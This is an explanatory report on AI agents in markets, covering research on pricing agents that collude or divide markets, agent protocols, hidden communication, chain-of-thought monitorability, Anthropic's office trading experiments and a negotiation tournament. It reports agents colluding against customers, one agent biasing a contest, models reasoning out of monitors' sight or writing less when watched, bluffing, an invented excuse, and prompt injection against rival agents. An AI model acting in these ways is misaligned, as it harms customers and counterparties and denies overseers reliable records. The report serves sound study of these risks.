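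Using models from different developers did not reliably protect customers. The market with one model from each developer was close to competitive, but the market shared by Gemini and Claude was the most profitable for sellers. Gemini always opened at 3.00, and the price then fell for about 30 rounds before settling. Because Gemini started high, its markets tended to settle high too, if the other sellers also stopped adjusting their prices.

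The number of sellers also matters. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested more capable models against copies of themselves. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 98 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, and GPT-5 captured 56 per cent. With three sellers, these figures fell to 36 and 27 per cent.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found other differences between agents that weaken collusion. Two copies of an open DeepSeek model that valued future profits charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The premium fell to 10 per cent when one of them valued only the current round's profits, and to 7 per cent when only one could see the other's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

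Keppo and colleagues report a premium of 11 per cent with four sellers, but they measure it against the competitive price for two sellers. Lee calculates a lower competitive price for four sellers under the same demand, and the premium over that price is about 23 per cent. More competitors do weaken collusion, but the published figure probably overstates the effect.

### Whether the set-up produces the result

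These markets have a handful of sellers, stable demand and no new entrants, and the agents have orders to maximise profit. One could object that this setup builds in collusion. The orders are realistic, since a firm would presumably give its pricing agent similar ones. Their wording is a more serious concern, because Lin and colleagues told their agents that making very little of a product, or none, could be justified if it raised profits. That is reasonable business advice, but it also points the agents towards dividing the market.

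Small changes in the wording of a prompt can have large effects on the prices agents set. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that GPT-4 agents charged more when their prompt stressed protecting profits than when it mentioned that undercutting a rival can increase sales. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Garra repeated the test with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the first prompt and 29 per cent with the second. Lee and Park found no significant effect from a similar hint on GPT-5 or two Claude models, though they ran each model only a few times per prompt.

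High prices don't prove collusion. In a cartel, a member that cuts its price can expect the others to punish it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for such punishment by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and comparing its rival's behavior with and without the cut. If the rival responds with cuts that make the first one unprofitable, it is enforcing the high price.

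Only one of the nine prompted pricing agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, punished the price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Many of the others seemed to follow crude rules of thumb. Multiplying every price by ten, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged, changed how competitive the agents appeared in six of seven tests. In a separate trading game, agents that could send one message per round mostly proposed acting together, but none threatened to punish a trader that failed to cooperate.

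Lee's results are consistent with this. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude only 18 per cent. DeepSeek could therefore charge a few cents less than Gemini and keep the extra profit.

Researchers could use Tran and Yu's method to study market division, which Tran and Yu did not test. They could force one agent back into selling the product it had left and see whether the other retaliated. The agents in Lin and colleagues' GPT-4.1 run stayed out, and Lin and colleagues inferred that they feared retaliation. But agents would also stay out if they had stopped experimenting. Customers pay the same high price in either case. If the agents stay out from habit, though, a better model or a bolder competitor might end the division, whereas a cartel with real punishments would resist both.

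### Pricing software in real markets

The best field evidence comes from two studies of older pricing software, both cited by Lee. Assad and colleagues found that where two German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose after both adopted such software, but not when only one did. Musolff found patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Both studies concern prices, not the division of products or territory, and neither involves language models.

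Keppo and colleagues note that Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares, but they say such uses are too recent to have produced much public data. In November 2026, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* still found few studies of agents trading together in a live market. It also points out that one firm's records can't show whether several firms' agents are colluding, so an investigator would need records from all the firms.

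### What competition law can reach

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Agreements between competitors to divide territories, customers or products are illegal *per se*, which means a court will not weigh their supposed benefits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites *Topco* (1972), in which the Supreme Court called dividing territories a classic example of a *per se* violation. If A and B agreed to split tea and coffee, they couldn't defend the agreement by showing that each makes its own product more cheaply.

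Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements to share markets. It also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. The treaty allows exceptions for agreements whose benefits reach customers, but market sharing rarely qualifies.

US and EU law both require more than parallel behaviour. The US Supreme Court said in *Theatre Enterprises* (1954) that acting alike is not in itself an offence. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel conduct proves coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains it. B has an innocent explanation for giving up tea, since tea costs it more to make. Firms also have to watch their rivals to compete. A court can order two firms to stop exchanging messages, but it would struggle to order B to sell a product with a thin margin or to ignore how A might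 respond.

The messages in Anthropic's private channel would probably be strong evidence of an agreement if a court treated them as the firms' own. The GPT-4.1 agents would leave only sales figures and private notes as evidence. Tran and Yu observe that competition law may not reach this kind of conduct because it targets agreements between people. Data sharing is a more concrete target for regulators, and the US Justice Department focused on it in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues found a smaller premium when one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices, which supports that approach.

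Even if the law covered tacit collusion, it would be hard to decide whom to hold liable. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to keep prices high but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less. A regulator looking for the firm that led prices up could therefore miss the firm that gained most, which might never have raised its price.

Penalties tied to the harm could avoid some of these difficulties. Garra found that a warning in the prompt reduced prices but left some above the competitive level, while deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level. A regulator in a simulation can calculate the competitive price exactly, but a real one would have to estimate it from a market where the agents might already have stopped competing.

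## The protocols and languages that agents use with each other

Anthropic's pricing agents agreed on minimum prices in plain English, so anyone with access to their channel could see what they were doing. Agents from different developers also need a common way to exchange messages, but it doesn't have to be one that people can read.

A communication protocol is a set of agreed rules for the form and order of messages. It can specify where to send a request, how to label the parts of a message and which replies may follow. The agents still decide what to ask for, what to offer and whether to tell the truth. The postmen's monotonic concession protocol also restricted the offers themselves, so a postman could never take back a concession. The commercial standards described here have no such rule. Firm A's agent could offer B's agent 60 per cent of the cluster in one message and 40 per cent in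 the next, and both messages would be valid.

### One request through A2A

Companies that wanted agents built on different software to work together used to write custom code for every pairing, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in April 2025 to replace that code with a common standard.

Suppose a planning agent needs a driving route and asks a routing agent from another company, which it has never dealt with before. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, uses a similar example. The exchange runs roughly as follows:

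1. **Discovery.** The planning agent downloads the routing agent's card, a short file at a fixed location on the other company's website. The card lists what the routing agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
2. **Request.** The planning agent sends a message asking for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. The routing agent opens a task, gives it an identifier and marks it first as submitted and then as working.
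3. **Messages.** If the routing agent needs more information, such as the departure time, it marks the task as needing input and waits. The planning agent replies under the same identifier. It can follow progress by checking at intervals, keeping a connection open or having updates sent to it.
4. **Result.** The routing agent delivers the route and marks the task as completed. It could instead mark the task as failed, cancelled or rejected. All four labels are final, so any further work needs a new task.

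These labels suit delegated work better than bargaining. A task can be labeled as waiting for input or complete, but A2A has no label for a deal that both sides have accepted or one that either side has broken. The two agents could haggle over the price of the route in their messages, but A2A would handle those messages the same way as a question about the departure time.

A2A does help with one kind of miscoordination. In Hammond and colleagues' ambulance test, nothing warned the two models that they had learned different driving rules. Under A2A, each request includes the sender's protocol version, and an agent that doesn't support it returns an error.

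### Connecting to agents and connecting to tools

The routing agent may need a map and live traffic data to find the route. It could get them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data sources. MCP therefore complements A2A, and Ghumare expects a typical A2A agent to use MCP for much of its work.

| | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| What it connects | One agent to another | An agent to tools and data |
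| Origin | Google, April 2025 | Anthropic, late 2024 |
| Current version | 1.0, frozen on 12 March 2026 | The version dated 28 July 2026 |
| Governing body | Agentic AI Foundation, since August 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation, since December 2025 |

The current version of MCP makes the protocol stateless, which means a server no longer has to remember a client's earlier requests. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes this version as a break with earlier ones. TFiR's *Model Context Protocol Goes Stateless for Enterprise AI* explains that the aim was to make MCP easier to run on a large scale.

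Neither standard now belongs to the company that created it. The Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took over A2A from Google in June 2025. That December it set up the Agentic AI Foundation, with founding contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. This matters to independent developers because a firm would be reluctant to depend on a standard that a competitor could change at will. More than 150 organisations support A2A, some of which compete directly with each other.

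Agents from different companies already communicate through the A2A protocol. The Chinese phone maker Huawei uses it to connect its assistant, Celia, to agents inside other companies' apps. In most of these exchanges, though, both agents are carrying out a request from the same user, so they have little to bargain over.

### What an opaque agent can prove

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is written for agents that are opaque to each other and cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". A company can therefore offer an agent's services to a rival without revealing the agent's model, data or instructions.

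Since version 1.0, an agent can also sign its card cryptographically. If the planning agent knows which key belongs to the routing company, it can confirm that the company issued the card and that nobody has altered it. This helps courts, trading platforms and reputation systems identify who is responsible for a broken promise.

But a signed card can't show whose interests the agent serves, the lowest price it would accept or whether it will keep its word. Even "completed" is only the routing agent's own report, so the planning agent still has to check the route. Fearon's problem of easily faked claims therefore remains, because a dishonest agent can send the same messages as an honest one, with an equally valid signature.

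Opacity also prevents agents from playing the program games described earlier using A2A alone. Two developers could attach a program or a proof to an A2A message, but they would need a separate agreement on how to check it and what it commits them to. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a company buying driving directions, but two firms dividing a cluster would need a contract and a way to enforce it from outside the protocol.

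### Protocols that agents write themselves

A2A standardizes the format of messages, but agents also need to understand their contents. For example, an agent that receives a correctly formatted message reporting a temperature of 38 can't interpret the number unless it knows whether the unit is Celsius or Fahrenheit.

In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) argue that no single format is versatile, cheap to run and easy to adopt. Natural language can express almost anything, but it is ambiguous, and running a language model on every message is expensive. A fixed format for bank data is cheap and precise, but it can't carry a conversation about the weather. Their system, Agora, lets agents use natural language for rare requests and write their own formats for common ones.

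Suppose Alice's agent often asks Bob's agent for weather forecasts. The two agree on a protocol document, a plain-text description of what each message should contain and what it means. A hash, a short code computed from the text, identifies the document, and Alice's agent attaches it to each request. At first, Bob's agent uses its language model to read the document and answer. If the requests keep coming, the model writes a small program to handle them, and Bob's agent no longer needs the model for them. If the program fails, both agents go back to natural language.

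A new protocol saves money only if agents use it enough times. Suppose an exchange costs 2 cents in natural language and almost nothing through a program, while agreeing on the protocol document and writing the program costs 20 cents. The protocol then pays for itself after about ten exchanges. Agents can also share these documents with others, so two agents that have never interacted may already have one in common.

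Marro and colleagues tested Agora on a network of 100 agents and found that it cost about a fifth as much as using natural language throughout. The agents also developed a protocol for a complex task from a single natural-language instruction, without human help. They ran on models from several developers, which is encouraging for cooperation between independently built systems, but one research team set up the whole network.

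The agents in the test wanted to understand each other. Agents with conflicting goals might also fight over the protocol. For example, a buyer's agent could propose a document that requires the seller to reveal its lowest price first, and a careless seller might accept this as only a question of format. Agora has no central authority, as *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) explains, so nobody outside the exchange would necessarily notice. The documents are in plain text, though, so a person who obtained one could read it.

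### What happened to Facebook's negotiating bots

People can lose track of what agents are doing if the agents' messages are in a form people can't read, if there are too many messages, or if the agents never write down the reasoning that matters. Two well-known stories about secret AI languages concern only the first of these problems.

In 2017 Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory published *Deal or No Deal?*, a study of agents that bargained over books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items and scored points for what it received. The agents first learned to imitate negotiations between people, then practised against each other to improve their scores.

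Facebook trained agents to negotiate with each other and scored them on their deals but not on their English. When both agents learned at the same time, their language drifted away from ordinary English, and one produced lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Many news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down its AI in alarm after it invented a secret language.

The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training. One agent continued learning while its partner kept the language it had learned from people. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected publicly that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI. He had suggested that the repeated words might stand for a number of items, which would make them a crude shorthand.

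Some agents in the study also learned to pretend to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later concede it. They did this in ordinary English, and even a person who read every word could not have spotted the bluff without knowing the agent's private values.

The drift also depended on both agents learning together. Agents from different developers normally train apart, so they have less chance to develop a shorthand. But if they kept memories of each other and negotiated every day, they could gradually develop one, as colleagues develop jargon.

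### What GibberLink did

In February 2025 the developers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built GibberLink at a hackathon run by the voice company ElevenLabs. In their video, an AI agent phones a hotel about a wedding, and another AI agent answers. Once they establish that both are AI, they switch from speech to beeps. Millions of people watched the video, and many took it as evidence that AI agents had invented a private language.

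Starkov and Pidkuiko had instructed the agents to switch to beeps if they recognised each other as AI. The beeps came from ggwave, an existing open-source program that turns text into sound and back, so the agents did not invent a language. They still wrote their messages as text, which the video showed on screen, and anyone with ggwave could have decoded the beeps.

Switching from speech to coded sound meant the agents no longer had to synthesize and recognise speech. A person listening in could not understand the call, but a company that kept the text would still have had a complete record of it.

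### Exchanging internal representations

Models can also communicate without producing any text. As a language model reads, it computes a list of numbers for each word or part of a word and stores them in the KV cache, which it uses when it writes. Normally, one model can help another only by writing out its analysis for the other to read. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connected the models' caches directly.

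Both models read the same question. A small network called a fuser then blends the first model's cache into the second's, and the second model writes the answer. In one test with two small Qwen models, this took 0.45 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds when the first model wrote out its analysis. The writing alone took 1.3 seconds. Fu and colleagues report that, across their tests, the method was on average 2.5 times as fast as exchanging text and about 3 to 5 per cent more accurate. It was 6 to 14 per cent more accurate than a single model working alone.

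The researchers tested models from Alibaba, Meta and Google, so the two models don't need to come from the same developer. But someone has to prepare each pair:

- **Access.** The fuser has to read one model's cache and change the other's. A company that sells its model only through a website or programming interface doesn't normally allow this.
- **A trained fuser.** The raw caches of two Qwen models were very different, even though both models came from Alibaba. Fu and colleagues trained their fusers on 500,000 examples, without changing the models themselves. A fuser works in one direction, so ten different models would need 90 fusers for each to send to every other.
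- **Matching parts.** Models divide text into different pieces and have different numbers of layers. The researchers matched the pieces by comparing their text, and paired the layers by starting from the last one in each model and working backwards.

Later in 2025, Jiaru Zou and colleagues avoided most of this preparation in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* by using copies of the same model, which need no fuser. They reported that their agents generated at least 70 per cent less text. The method suits a company running many copies of one model, but it doesn't help independently developed agents that run on different models.

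Agents with conflicting goals also have reasons to avoid these exchanges. In a preliminary experiment, Fu and colleagues gave a model worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the part of the cache for the examples. The model still answered 62.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 58.4 per cent when it had never seen the examples. The cache for the question evidently still contained some information from the deleted text. An agent that shares its cache after reading its principal's instructions might therefore reveal the highest price it could pay.

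Accepting a cache is risky too, because it lets the other side alter the agent's thinking rather than just tell it something. Agents therefore seem more likely to exchange caches inside one company than between two companies that are bargaining. The tests used models with at most 14 billion parameters, which answered exam-style questions and did not negotiate.

### Too much to read

Even when agents write only plain English, their principals may not have time to read it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues reported that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

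*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's estimates for individual departments. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week of agents' output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

Reading about 6.4 million words at that speed would take 424 hours. A week has only 168 hours, so even an engineer who never slept could read less than half of them in a week.

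Anthropic builds these agents and uses them far more heavily than most companies, and nobody needs to read every line of a routine job. The figures also cover everything the agents wrote, not just messages to other agents. But they count only reading time, and someone checking a negotiation would also have to look up facts, compare offers and work out what a clause implies.

Waiting for approval also delays agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80 per cent of the delays in Anthropic's Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. In response, employees have built tools to track their agents' work, and some use one agent to sort the requests from others. Sorting requests this way saves time, but the employee depends on the sorting agent to recognise what is important.

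### Reasoning that agents never write down

A log of messages shows what agents said to each other, but not why. To learn why, developers often rely on the reasoning that a model writes for itself before it acts, known as its chain of thought. Without it, Anthropic would not have known that the Rust agent in the backend experiment had tried to bias the contest in its own favour.

That source of evidence is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended (*Technical primer*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on tests, that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*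 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the same tests.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier.

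Many bargaining decisions need far less thought than that. In the earlier example from Fearon's model, A needs only a few lines of calculation to choose between a safe demand and a risky one, and a capable agent could probably do this without writing any of them down. Its log would then contain the demand and perhaps a polite justification, but not the decision to risk a fight.

AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to do this, the test doesn't show how often it happens in normal use. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know they are being monitored.

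OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests why the trend may continue. Models that predict text better are better at reasoning without writing it down, as are models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models can both give a model more control over what it writes. Developers use these methods to make models more capable, so avoiding the side effects would mean giving up some capability.

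Monitoring still works in many cases. AISI finds it useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires a long chain of reasoning. A complicated scheme to divide a market over several months may therefore be more likely to leave written traces than a single misleading offer.

### What people could restore, and at what cost

Keeping logs is the easiest remedy, and it works well when agents are only encoding ordinary text. A company using something like GibberLink could save each message before its agent turns it into sound. With Agora, it would also need to save the protocol documents, since a row of numbers means little without them. The main drawback is that a full record of a negotiation might reveal a firm's price limits to anyone who obtained it. Under A2A, each company controls only its own records, so resolving a dispute could require both sets.

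Translation is harder when the agents exchange caches, because there is no original text to recover. The receiving model could describe in words what it had received, but a person would have no direct way to check the description. One possible test is to give the description to a fresh copy of that model and see whether the copy reaches the same answers. The description would probably lose some information, since models using Cache-to-Cache were more accurate than models exchanging written analysis.

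Requiring plain language avoids the need for translation, but the experiments suggest that it is slower and more expensive. Cache-to-Cache was on average 2.5 times as fast as text, and Agora's mixture of formats cost about a fifth as much as natural language alone. A few extra seconds and cents would hardly matter for a contract worth millions, but they could matter a great deal for agents that trade small amounts of computing time thousands of times an hour. A compromise would be to require plain language for the rules of the exchange and the final terms, and to allow compact data in between.

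None of these measures gives people more time to read. An engineer whose agents produce output that would take 424 hours to read could read a random 2 per cent of it in about eight and a half hours. If two agents discussed an improper deal in 50 exchanges, a random 2 per cent sample of exchanges would include at least one of them about 64 per cent of the time. If they mentioned it only once, the chance would be 2 per cent. Summaries by another agent can cover more of the output, but the reader has to trust them.

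Logs and plain-language rules can't recover reasoning that an agent never wrote down. A developer could choose a model that needs to write more in order to think, but that model would probably negotiate less well, putting the firm at a disadvantage if its rivals did not do the same. Checking the agreement may be more practical than checking the motives behind it. A person could compare the six-term contract from CT-Bench with the board in a few minutes, even without knowing that Blue had lied during the negotiation.

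## An office market run by agents

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Each agent was a delegate, meaning it closed deals in its principal's place. No employee could approve, change or stop a deal once trading began. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, describes how the market worked and what happened to people whose agents ran on a weaker model than their colleagues' agents.

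### From interview to sale

Each employee first spent less than ten minutes talking to Claude, which asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. Everyone had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what the agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

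The agents traded on Slack, a workplace chat service, taking turns in random order. On each turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The market had no negotiation protocol like the postmen's monotonic concession, so the agents bargained in their own words.

One employee, Rowan, had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. It advertised for a bike and said it could spend up to $100. Another employee's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. Rowan's agent pointed out that the bike needed work and offered $55, and they settled on $65. Rowan's agent had revealed the most it could pay, which a bargainer in Fearon's model would keep secret, but the seller's agent still opened well below that figure.

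Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, using the same interviews. Only one run was real, in which the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

### Separating the model from the person

In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference, or which market was real, until they had answered a survey. The real market was one of the two all-Opus markets, so nobody lost money because of a Haiku agent.

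Anthropic assigned models at random, which separated the effect of the model from differences between the traders. If people had chosen their own models, the keenest traders might have picked Opus and also owned the most attractive goods, so their higher earnings would be weak evidence about the model. Some people also had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare how the same person did with the same goods and instructions under each model.

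| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the effects on prices and on the number of deals are significant and the other two are not. The median sale price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so the price effects are about a fifth of the median or an eighth of the mean.

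Some individual gaps were much larger. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and rival bidders pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. When Haiku sold the folding bike to Rowan, it got $38, compared with $65 when Opus sold it.

Random assignment doesn't remove selection bias from the price estimates, because an item has a price only if it sells, and the agents determined which items sold and to whom. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the estimates partly reflect that and not only its haggling. Anthropic acknowledges that this could overstate the effect. A stricter comparison used only the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model. Opus got $3.64 more for these items on average.

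Every extra dollar an Opus seller earned came from a buyer, so the price advantage only moved money between employees. Additional deals can create value, because both sides expect to gain from them. But the real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199. The comparison is rough because one of those three was also all-Opus, but it gives no clear sign that stronger agents increased trade overall. Opus users in the mixed markets may simply have won deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. If so, each person has a reason to pay for a better agent, but most of the advantage disappears if everybody does.

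### Why the disadvantage was hard to see

Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred Haiku's results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three.

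These people could notice more easily than most customers would, because Anthropic showed them their results from all four markets before the survey. The seller of the bike could see both prices. In an ordinary market she would see only the $38.

This may be partly because a fair deal can still be much worse than another available deal. If the owner of the bike would have taken $30, selling it for $38 is a gain for her, and she can't tell from the sale that a different agent would have got $27 more.

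The price gap was also small, at less than $15 a person, because the average participant made between five and six deals in each market. Someone might reasonably prefer the market where they got a book they really wanted, even if they paid a little more for it. So the survey can't fully separate people who missed the difference from people who noticed it and didn't much mind.

Anthropic calls the result uncomfortable because people with weak agents might never learn that they were losing out. They would also be less likely to switch to a competitor, which is the usual remedy for poor service. One possible check is to have a second model replay a negotiation and compare the prices, much as Anthropic did with its parallel markets. Published prices would also help, though the pricing experiments suggest that sellers could use them to avoid competing.

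The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues they would meet again, which probably made the bargaining gentler than it would be between strangers or firms. One of them told Claude that it was important to be thought of as nice. One of the more favourable findings was that 46 per cent would pay for such a service, but volunteers from an AI company are a poor guide to what the public would do. With more money at stake, people would presumably check their agents' deals more carefully, but a stronger agent would also have more to gain from each deal.

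### Asking an agent to bargain hard

Some participants wanted friendly negotiators, while others wanted aggressive ones. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could easily be chance. Hard bargaining had no significant effect on whether items sold.

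The agents followed instructions about style, as the cowboy example shows, so they probably weren't ignoring the tougher instructions. But a market of 69 people is too small to rule out a modest effect. The advantage from using Opus was only about $2.50 per item, so a $1 effect from tougher instructions could have gone undetected.

The agents also said things nobody had told them to say. One explained a delay in arranging a day out with a colleague's dog by claiming to have been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The invention did no harm, and the outing went ahead. But a similar invention about an item's condition could mislead a buyer, and the seller might not know the agent had said it.

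### What a five-minute chat leaves out

After the market closed, one participant found that his agent had bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had inferred his tastes very accurately but had no information about his possessions. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) studied this kind of gap in a simpler market.

Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. They had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read, then each sent an agent to trade with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. The participants also ranked ten books themselves, and Anthropic compared their rankings with the ones their agents produced from the chat.

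Given any two of the ten books, the agent and its principal agreed on the better one 61 per cent of the time. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, though guessing would get 50 per cent. Of the 45 possible pairs, the agents were right on about 27, compared with about 22 or 23 by guessing.

Errors of this size can spoil a trade even when both agents bargain well. Suppose two agents swap books because each predicts that its principal will prefer the new one, and each prediction has a 61 per cent chance of being right, independently of the other. Both people end up better off in only 37 per cent of such swaps. In 15 per cent, both would have been happier keeping what they had. Real agents would probably do better when the difference between two books was large, but the example shows how much less likely a deal is to benefit both people when it depends on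 two predictions being right.

The participants' own rankings help separate bad trading from bad information. If an agent gets the book it ranked first, but its principal ranked that book seventh, the agent traded well but didn't learn its principal's preferences from the chat. Anthropic found that the agents generally traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they didn't know enough about their principals.

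In Fearon's model, each side knows what it wants, but a delegate may not know what the person it represents wants. If it is pursuing the wrong book, negotiating more skilfully won't correct the mistake. A longer interview might therefore have improved the results more than a better trading strategy.

Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the first market, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, and the reruns make it less likely that this result came from one lucky round of trading. But both experiments used only Claude agents, and the book exchange tested only the instructions Anthropic chose, which may not have been the best available.

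### A tournament of prompts

A negotiation competition shows how much prompts can matter when people work hard on them. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so any lasting difference between them had to come from the prompts.

The researchers took the idea from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in the 1980s had experts submit strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent bargained with every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The version later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where several of the researchers work.

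In the final round, agents negotiated the sale of a chair, a lease between a landlord and a tenant, and a job offer. Price was the only issue in the chair sale. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so each side could give way on something it cared little about in return for something it valued, as Bill and Jack did with their nine objects. The organisers scored agents on how much they won for themselves, how much value the two sides created together, what impression they left on the other agent and how quickly they reached a deal.

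The researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, rate how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth. Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often in every kind of negotiation, and they earned more points overall in the lease and job negotiations. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents took a smaller share and dominant ones took a larger share.

A warm agent can earn more in total than a tougher one while getting worse terms in each deal. Suppose the warm agent closes 90 negotiations out of 100 and averages 50 points per deal, while the tougher agent closes 70 and averages 60. The warm agent finishes with 4,500 points and the tougher one with 4,200. Which style is better depends on how much an agent loses when talks fail. A seller with ten other buyers waiting loses little, but the two firms sharing a cluster have nobody else to bargain with.

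The winning agent combined standard frameworks for preparing a negotiation, like those taught in business schools, with techniques that work only for AI. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two techniques that existing negotiation theory doesn't fully explain. One is to have the agent reason step by step before it answers. The other is prompt injection, in which an agent slips text into its messages to make the other agent act against its own principal's wishes.

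Prompt injection succeeds when a model fails to distinguish its opponent's words from its principal's instructions. Every agent in the tournament used GPT-4o-mini, so they all started with the same weakness. A trick that works on that model might fail against another developer's, and a winning prompt might do worse in a tournament with mixed models. Warmth may transfer better, since people who bargained against the agents gave ratings of the experience that correlated moderately with other agents' ratings (0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

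Differences in design may explain why instructions mattered in the competition but barely mattered in the office market. The competition's participants tested their prompts against other agents, revised them after a preliminary round and then had five more days to improve them, while the office employees gave a few remarks in a short interview. The competition also produced enough negotiations to detect small effects. Because it used only one model, it can't show whether a good prompt makes up for a weak model.

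### Bargaining across developers

On 5 December 2026, Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading AI models. Yale said the analysis gave some of the clearest answers yet about which system comes out ahead and why, but Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) points out that the announcement named neither the models nor the winner.

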